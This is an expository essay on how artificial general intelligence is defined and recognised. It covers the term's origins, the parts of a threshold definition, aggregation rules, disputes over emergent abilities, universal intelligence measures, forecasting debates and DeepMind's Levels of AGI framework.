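# Recognising Artificial General Intelligence: Capability Thresholds, Tests and Declarations

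## What AGI means and what a threshold definition consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad, roughly human-level ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as a chess program that may beat every living player but be unable to read a letter. Definitions differ on how broad the ability must be and which humans set the level. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Two weeks before the article, OpenAI had suggested that its new model Astra might have brought AGI or made it imminent.

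Most definitions of AGI set a capability threshold, a stated level of measured ability at which a system goes into the category.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that fully automated weapons production would push rival states into an arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. These machines did not have to be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to the job, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks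 such as running a mine or planning a battle. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote him in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, so the quotation reads as a claim about every kind of work.

The name came into wide use through Goertzel and Shane Legg, neither of whom knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. Legg also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which dates the episode to 2001.

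In the book, AGI meant systems with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control that could solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were created. That definition does not compare machines with people. The two earliest uses of the term therefore called for different tests, since Gubrud's depended on whether a machine could take a person's place and Goertzel and Pennachin's on whether it could learn what nobody had prepared it for.

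The term AGI appealed to researchers partly as a protest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that researchers adopted it because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone else was doing frivolous work. She points out that many "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

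### Why the arrival of AGI needs a test

Anyone in the field can see an aeroplane leave the ground, so one good flight is enough to show that it can fly, even if people later disagree about who flew first.

No single performance can demonstrate general ability, because it covers an open-ended range of tasks, including some that nobody has tried yet. Machines also approach the human level at different rates on different tasks. *What is AGI?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, noted that computers were already vastly superhuman at some tasks, about as good as people at others, and worse at the rest. It described a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that a team had built by combining the best narrow programs. This system would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most, and it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. Someone who saw only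 what it did best could easily mistake it for AGI.

Experts have made roughly this mistake. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would mean that ultra-intelligent machines were close. When MIRI wrote, machines had been beating the best human players for about fifteen years, and AGI still looked decades off.

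AGI has no obvious moment of arrival, so building it is only one of four jobs. Somebody has to define AGI by writing down what a system must be able to do, engineers have to build the system, testers have to measure it against the definition, and somebody has to declare that it has met the definition. The "coffee test", which Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012, shows how different these jobs are. A robot passes if it can go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Writing that definition took no engineering, unlike building the robot. A tester then has to pick the houses, decide how long the robot may take and settle whether its makers may help it when it gets stuck. If the robot succeeds in nine houses out of ten, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to pass.

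### The six pieces

"Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" sounds like a definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, lists what the phrase leaves open: which humans, at which tasks, under what conditions of access and effort. The same preprint finds that popular definitions based on performance also fix no set of tasks, no rule for combining the scores and no condition for success. Supply all of these, add a statement of which ability the whole exercise is about, and the result is a complete threshold definition. Its six pieces are the ability claimed, the tasks, the reference group, the pass mark, the aggregation rule and the test conditions. As a formula:

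S is AGI if A(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ t

S is the system, and each p is its performance on one of n tasks, relative to a reference group H and under test conditions C. The aggregation rule A turns the n results into one number, and t is the pass mark. The claimed ability has no symbol. The left-hand side is meant to measure it, but the arithmetic cannot guarantee that it does.

Proposed definitions of AGI differ on which ability a system must have. Some set the threshold by comparison with human performance, some by the ability to learn new tasks, and some by the ability to do economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, states that its definition concerns human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. A system could in principle meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

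The tasks used to define AGI have changed over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with handling objects, and common definitions, as Mitchell tells Scientific American, lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. There may be good reasons for leaving out physical tasks, but doing so made the threshold easier to reach. Aguilera Briones therefore wants the range of tasks settled before anyone sees a system's results, and any later change declared openly, so that the party claiming AGI can't choose tasks that suit its system.

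The reference group is the set of people with whom testers compare the system. Average adults, well-educated adults and specialists give three different thresholds for the same exam. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school because, they argue, real-world work requires knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. This choice is reasonable, but not the only one possible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and objects that "human-level" has no agreed tasks, aggregation of abilities or resource budget. This objection is part of a wider case that the term is too vague to define.

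A threshold definition also needs a pass mark. A system that scores above the median person on every ability has matched at least half the sample, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on every ability has matched nearly all of it. Burnell and colleagues describe both profiles but don't call either one AGI. They also mention a stricter standard, beating the best person in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

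Test conditions cover everything about how a test runs, including the instructions, the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and any human help. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, including the same response format. Many definitions don't specify these conditions. Aguilera Briones argues that if a definition leaves out whether the system must act on its own initiative, a judge cannot know whether a good answer to a careful prompt counts. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should pass for human in conversation, left even more unspecified. It offered $100,000 for a program that fooled about half the judges over thirty minutes, but the exact conditions would not be set until some program had won a smaller prize, and by 2013 none had.

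In a few proposals, most of the pieces already exist. Goertzel also suggested a "robot college student test", which a robot passes by enrolling at a human university, taking classes in the same way as humans and getting its degree. The university has already set the tasks, the pass mark and the rules for combining marks, and its other students could serve as the reference group. The phrase "in the same way as humans" is still imprecise, and the choice of university and degree is left open.

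### One set of scores, several verdicts

The aggregation rule is the easiest of the six pieces to overlook, but it can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that a test has three tasks and that each score is the percentage of the reference group that the system outperforms. The system scores 95, 90 and 40, and the pass mark is 70. These scores are a mild example of what researchers call a jagged profile, a mix of great strengths and weaknesses that is rare in people. The system passes if the rule uses the mean, which is 75, but fails if it uses the minimum, which is 40, because the minimum rule requires every task to reach the pass mark.

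Other rules fall between the ordinary mean and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent r. Each average is the r-th root of the mean of the scores after they are raised to the power r. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and lowering r gives low scores more weight. The result approaches the geometric mean as r goes to 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as r goes to minus infinity. Fourati applied these averages to scores in ten areas of ability that Hendrycks's team had published for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025.

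| Aggregation rule | Scores of 95, 90 and 40 | Verdict at a pass mark of 70 | GPT-5, ten areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | pass | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 69.9 | fail | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 64.3 | fail | 0 |
| Minimum | 40 | fail | 0 |

On the geometric mean the three-task system misses by less than a tenth of a point. GPT-5's figures fall much faster because it had scored zero in one area, the storage of long-term memories. Even the 16 flatters it a little: the geometric mean of any list with a zero in it is zero, and Fourati gets a higher number by replacing zeros with a tiny constant so that the formula does not collapse. (Fortune (2026) gives the ordinary mean as 57. The difference is too small to matter here.)

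Fourati argues that the ordinary mean lets excellence in one area offset total failure in another, whereas human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory. That seems a fair objection when a system cannot store a memory. But the minimum ignores every improvement outside the weakest area, as Fourati concedes, and his preferred measure instead averages over exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. MIRI also doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs, and if that is right, a minimum rule over such a list would exclude every human. The minimum makes most sense for basic tasks that nearly any adult can do. For specialist tasks, some allowance for weak areas is hard to avoid.

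Changing the other parts of the definition can change the result just as easily. If the testers give the third task double weight, the mean drops to 66 and the system fails under the averaging rule too. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its own weights are one of many possible configurations. If the testers drop the third task, the system passes under either rule. If they keep the task but compare the system with all adults instead of trained specialists, its score of 40 might become 75. Letting the system use a calculator could have the same effect, though this is the only one of these changes that alters what the system does.

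### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. The harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during the test, and it can change the score considerably. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. One remedy is to hold the harness constant. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs nine benchmarks through one shared harness.

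Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance a model is capable of, for instance by wording the instructions in several ways. A low score after little elicitation may be due more to the lack of effort than to the model's limits.

A false positive is a verdict that a system is AGI when it lacks the required ability. This can happen when the test questions were in the system's training data and it is repeating answers, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for private questions that no developer has seen. A false negative is a verdict that a system falls short when it has the ability, which can happen when testers fail to elicit that ability. Which error is worse depends on how the verdict will be used. Aguilera Briones notes that people who want an early trigger for protective measures can rationally accept false positives, while they are unacceptable in a public ruling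 that AGI has arrived.

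## Why building a system and recognising its level are separate problems

Whether a system meets a definition of AGI is a separate question from whether anyone has good grounds for thinking it does. A laboratory may build AGI and recognise it, or build it without noticing, a false negative that could last for months or years. It may also declare AGI without having built it, which is a false positive, or neither build AGI nor claim to have done so. Recognising AGI requires good grounds for the claim, so a company that declared AGI to impress investors and happened to be right would only have guessed correctly.

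Physicists have faced a similar problem. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. Most of the radioactivity they detected came from fragments of uranium atoms they had split. They had achieved nuclear fission without knowing it, and announced a discovery that their evidence did not support. The mistake lasted until chemists in Berlin identified one of the fragments at the end of 1938.

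### Training on a proxy

The main reason to expect a gap of this kind in AI is the way developers train language models. In the first stage, the model reads a huge body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The formula does not refer to arithmetic, translation or chess. But some of the text contains sums, and a model that can add will predict the figures after an equals sign better than one that cannot. Training therefore favours changes to the model that help it add. Developers use the loss as a proxy, reducing it because useful abilities tend to follow, but abilities they did not seek follow too.

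The loss is also a poor guide to which abilities have appeared. It is an average over very many tokens (perplexity expresses the same average on another scale), so a small improvement could come from better spelling of rare surnames or from the first signs of algebra. To find out whether the model has begun to learn algebra, someone has to think of testing it on algebra problems and then run the test.

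Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The argument is weaker for skills trained this way, because a laboratory that trains a model on competition mathematics knows to test its mathematics. But the laboratory still has to find out how far the skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

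Evolution may be a precedent for general ability arising unplanned. In the online discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one commenter pointed out that human brains did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering, and that those abilities came with the solutions to quite different problems. This is a single case, and it is weaker evidence that people would overlook such ability, because no engineers were observing the process.

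Chain-of-thought reasoning is a more direct example, because researchers found it in models that had already finished training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google preceded each question with a few worked examples that showed the intermediate steps. Google's largest language model at the time then solved about 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from about 18%. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave no examples and only added the phrase "Let's think step by step". This raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

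Neither group changed the models' weights, the internal numbers that training sets. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing out the steps lets it use earlier results when it produces later ones. The models could already do this when training ended, and their scores had been low because testers had not yet asked in the right way. However, the problems were only school arithmetic, and the ability did not stay hidden for long because many researchers were experimenting on similar models. The example is therefore too weak to support a prediction that AGI will go unnoticed for years.

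### The dispute over emergent abilities

If new abilities appear abruptly as models grow, developers will have little warning of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that abilities do appear this way. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, smaller models scored close to zero, and scores jumped at a certain size.

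Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
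|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

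Later work did not fully settle the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to forecast when larger models could do the task without it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

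Some jumps result from how the tests are scored, some probably do not, and forecasters can predict at least a few of them. The case for separating building from recognition holds either way, because even a perfectly smooth curve is useful only to someone who has chosen the task and plotted the scores.

### Why builders need measures

Engineers might reply that nobody builds anything this difficult without measuring it along the way. Legg and Veness (2011) take roughly this view in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They believe that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to track their progress. They also describe how a designer can decide whether to keep a new version of a system by running it and the old version on the same sample of tests, so that neither gets easier ones. If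 building AGI requires many such decisions, its builders should know roughly how capable their system is when they reach it.

Developers need measures to guide their work, but these need not measure general ability, and training loss does not. MIRI also noted that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either.

Another reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. By the same reasoning, recognising AGI should be easier than building it.

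Inspecting the result works for a single task. If a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, anyone can check that it succeeded. But a claim that a system is general covers tasks nobody has tried, so there is no finished result to inspect. MIRI gives the example of a scientist in the 1960s, who might well have taken a self-driving car as capable as Google's for a sign of AGI, since it had to act quickly and on its own in a complicated world. Google managed it partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. A passenger could have confirmed that the car drove well, but would have been wrong to infer general ability from that.

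In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter draw the same contrast with chess. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. The games they played show only who won, so a tester has to change the rules to learn about this difference.

### A measure over every possible environment

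Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence as broadly as they could and, after reviewing about 70 informal definitions, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and change its guesses.

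The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million, so each simple environment counts for far more than a complex one.

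The formula lacks a human reference group and a pass mark, two of the six parts of a threshold definition. It could be used to rank two systems, but not to determine whether either was AGI.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never stop. No general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its approximation but can never confirm that the answer is exact.

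Their remedy was to sample random programs written in a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols. They treated each program as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of turns and averaged the rewards. Short programs turn up more often in a random draw, so they automatically get more weight in the average. The researchers discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

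This gives a usable number with a margin of error, but the number depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Veness explain that a language built around lists would favour environments involving lists, so a designer who wanted a higher score would do best to concentrate on those. The preference for simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. This objection matters because the weights determine which abilities count most.

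### Can a program certify AGI?

*The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent has to satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The agent must reach the score θ on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, it may fail up to one task in twenty on average. It must also learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks and accurately estimate its own chances of success.

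The paper's undecidability theorem is that no program can read the code of any agent and always finish with a correct answer on whether that agent is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide every case of any non-trivial question about what other programs do. The proof also assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate an agent at work on a task, that the verdict depends only on behaviour, and that some agents qualify and others do not. One corollary is that no agent can have an infallible procedure for certifying AGI, in itself or in a successor it designs.

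Rice's theorem may not apply to these agents, because it concerns programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's agents must keep within a budget. With a fixed time limit, a checker can run the agent on a task until it finishes or its time runs out, and get a result either way. If the set of tasks is finite, the checker could in principle run them all. If the set is infinite, some cases are undecidable again, but a checker that can compute the distribution could still calculate the success rate to any desired precision. It would be unable to decide only for agents whose success rate is exactly at the pass mark.

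Even at face value, the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible agent. Programmers regularly prove that a particular program will stop, even though no method works for all programs. Testers may likewise reach a sound verdict on a particular system.

Another of the paper's results, which matters more to testers, is that no finite record of an agent's performance can settle whether the agent is AGI for every possible distribution of tasks. Suppose an agent fails at one kind of task, which makes up 2% of the distribution. A random sample of 50 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of that kind. With 200 tasks, the chance falls to about 2%. If the kind is common in real work but absent from the testers' distribution, no amount of sampling will reveal the failure.

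Sampling does work well for a fixed distribution. If a system passes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. This assumes the system has not learned from the test tasks. If it has, *The Relativity of AGI* gives a limit of √(2I/n) on the expected gap between its average score on n of those tasks and its average on new ones, where I measures how much the system absorbed from the n tasks. When a system has memorised them, I is large and the limit is of little use.

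In practice, testers can't draw the sample at random because nobody has a list of everything a skilled adult can do. They choose instead from tasks that somebody has thought to write down, and often from those that are easy to mark.

### Seeing AGI coming

Recognising AGI when it arrives is a different problem from predicting its arrival, and for a given technology one can be easy and the other hard. Anyone watching in 1903 could see the Wright brothers' machine fly, but in 1901 Wilbur Wright had told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

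Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), gives one reason to expect little warning before AGI arrives. General intelligence may depend on several components that help one another, which he calls cognitive synergy. A system with most of the components may then perform much worse than the number it has would suggest, and a specialised program could easily beat it on any given test. If he is right, a low score is weak evidence that AGI is far off, and a high score may only show that somebody built a program for the test. Language models are a poor fit for the prediction of little warning, since their scores on broad sets of tests have climbed fairly steadily, but the concern about specialised programs still applies to them.

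Yudkowsky argues more broadly that no sign before AGI itself will convince everyone that it is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky infers that people fear looking foolish. He thinks a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that leaving is now acceptable. He expects signs of AGI to be more like the smoke, because people can always argue about what the signs mean.

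Yudkowsky argues from history that even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Early successes also mislead, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory was therefore better evidence about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky's examples include only cases in which experts were surprised, and he concedes that people who said a breakthrough was fifty years away were sometimes right.

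He also thinks that experts' forecasts have little basis. At a conference he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, those asked when machines could fully automate all occupations gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. This contrast may be weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears because, as commenters on the essay noted, the first group had just answered questions about a series of individual occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later.

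Even a running AGI may be hard to recognise, though Yudkowsky makes an exception for "an actual running AGI", as if it would be unmistakable. He had suggested that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI. A later reader of the essay wrote that ChatGPT seemed smart in exactly that way, and asked whether it was therefore AGI or the impression was wrong.

Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts replied that people do not usually escape danger, even fire, in the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the group stays seated even though an alarm also rings. She thinks alarms mostly work by waking people or giving an authority a reason to order them out. Concern about other risks, such as damage to the ozone layer, has generally grown as evidence accumulated and a few people were willing to risk embarrassment. In her view, the fear of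 looking frightened slows this process but does not stop it, so people should read the available signs and correct for a bias towards calm.

A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of her essay, objected that there is little evidence of people coordinating well before a risk arrives, and cited the response to COVID-19 as a counterexample. That seems a strong objection to the hope that gradual concern will be enough, but it is weaker against her narrower point that people can become worried, and some can act, without a single decisive event.

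Grace also observes that fire alarms are things people build. Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings, when doing so did not look like panic. She suggests, not entirely seriously, an alarm that would sound from every building when developers reached GPT-7 and stop only after the responsible authorities had checked that it was safe. It would need an agreed trigger and somebody with the authority to act on it, but nobody would first have to decide whether GPT-7 was AGI.

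## Thresholds set against human performance

Humans are the only example of general intelligence everyone accepts, so most definitions of AGI compare a system with people. It is hard to specify which people and which tasks to use in the comparison. Google DeepMind has tried twice, in 2023 and 2026. Between those attempts, Hendrycks's team made a separate one that draws on human intelligence tests.

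### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing ideas of AGI before proposing its own. The nine range from Turing's conversation test to a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. The paper draws six principles from the review.

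They argue that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not think like a person or be conscious to qualify. Consciousness would also be an impractical test, since scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in machines. The tasks should be mental, so AGI needs no robot body, but they should include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The tasks should also resemble things people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically.

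Morris and colleagues would judge a system by its demonstrated ability. One that can do an accountant's work would count even if no firm used it, because legal, social and ethical obstacles could keep a capable system out of use. They also think a definition should measure both generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model whose code or mathematics is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They prefer a series of stages to a single threshold, citing the levels of driving automation as a precedent.

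The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
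| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching the required performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The researchers recommended that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks when they release it, because the overall level hides the variation.

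The grid makes disagreements about AGI easier to see but doesn't settle them, because people can agree on a system's level and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to level 1, and OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work is nearer to level 4.

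### Which tasks, how many, and which adults

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark for the levels. They leave open which tasks a test should include, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent despite performing unevenly.

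Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 80 of them but does no better than an unskilled person on the other 20. The system is Competent AGI (level 2) if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023, if "most" means 90%. If learning new skills is required and is among the 20, the system falls short of level 2 under either reading.

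The phrase "skilled adults" is just as loose. Percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That works for writing, but most fields have no natural cutoff for who counts as skilled. A chess player who beats 90% of the people who know the rules might lose to nearly everyone at a good club.

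Morris and colleagues run into this difficulty when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and a system can beat most of the public without beating nine out of ten illustrators. They describe their placements as approximate. The standard for general systems may also be higher than the word "competent" suggests. If the tasks include specialist work, a Competent AGI would have to match the median lawyer at law, the median translator at translation and so on, which no single person can do.

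Morris and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 2 is Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users do not know how to word their requests. Their principle about demonstrated ability supports the higher rating, but they also want benchmarks to approximate performance in actual use, which supports the lower one. Testers would need to decide how much elicitation to allow before they could give the system a level.

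Setting a threshold against human performance also requires deciding which aids the people may use. For a self-driving car, Morris and colleagues think the informative comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. As more people use AI at work, the same reasoning would raise the human baseline, and a system could drop a level without getting any worse.

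Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the other side of the grid, where a system is either narrow or general with nothing in between. Lassiter and Bent report that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. This seems an improvement, because a system that can do half of all office work fits neither label well. The scale would still need an agreed list of tasks.

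Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete list of tasks, so they recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new ones. Testers can show fairly easily that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached the level takes longer, because it must pass the great majority of the tasks, including new ones, until any undiscovered failures are probably too specialised to matter.

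That is a sensible stopping rule, but it relies on testers trying hard to find failures. Aguilera Briones observes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks, and that choosing benchmarks and certifying results remain linked to DeepMind, which also builds the systems.

### Autonomy on a scale of its own

Morris and colleagues exclude autonomy from their definition of AGI and rate it on a separate six-level scale. At level 0, people do everything without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, at level 2 a consultant that summarises documents on request, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4, "Expert", the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

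Greater ability makes greater autonomy practical but does not require it. Morris and colleagues expected that Emerging AGI could serve as a consultant and Competent AGI as a collaborator, but that a fully autonomous agent would probably need Virtuoso AGI or better. Each increase in autonomy also brings new risks, such as people losing skills when they rely on a tool, or misalignment when an agent acts alone. People may therefore choose less autonomy than a system could support, just as a learner might practise in an ordinary car even after self-driving cars are common.

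*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticises these autonomy levels for describing how people choose to deploy a system rather than the system's capacity to direct itself. This is accurate, and Morris and colleagues intended it, since they say they are characterising styles of interaction between people and AI. But it means the levels cannot help anyone recognise AGI. A company can let a weak model run unsupervised or keep a very strong one as a tool, and in both cases the level would reflect the company's decision.

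### DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026

Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg also worked on DeepMind's next attempt, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. It replaces the open-ended list of tasks with ten mental faculties taken from research on human cognition. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

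Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally plot where the system falls within the human range on each faculty. They should use several kinds of task for each faculty, because the format alone can raise or lower a score, and repeat the tests, because a model may give very different answers to the same question. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

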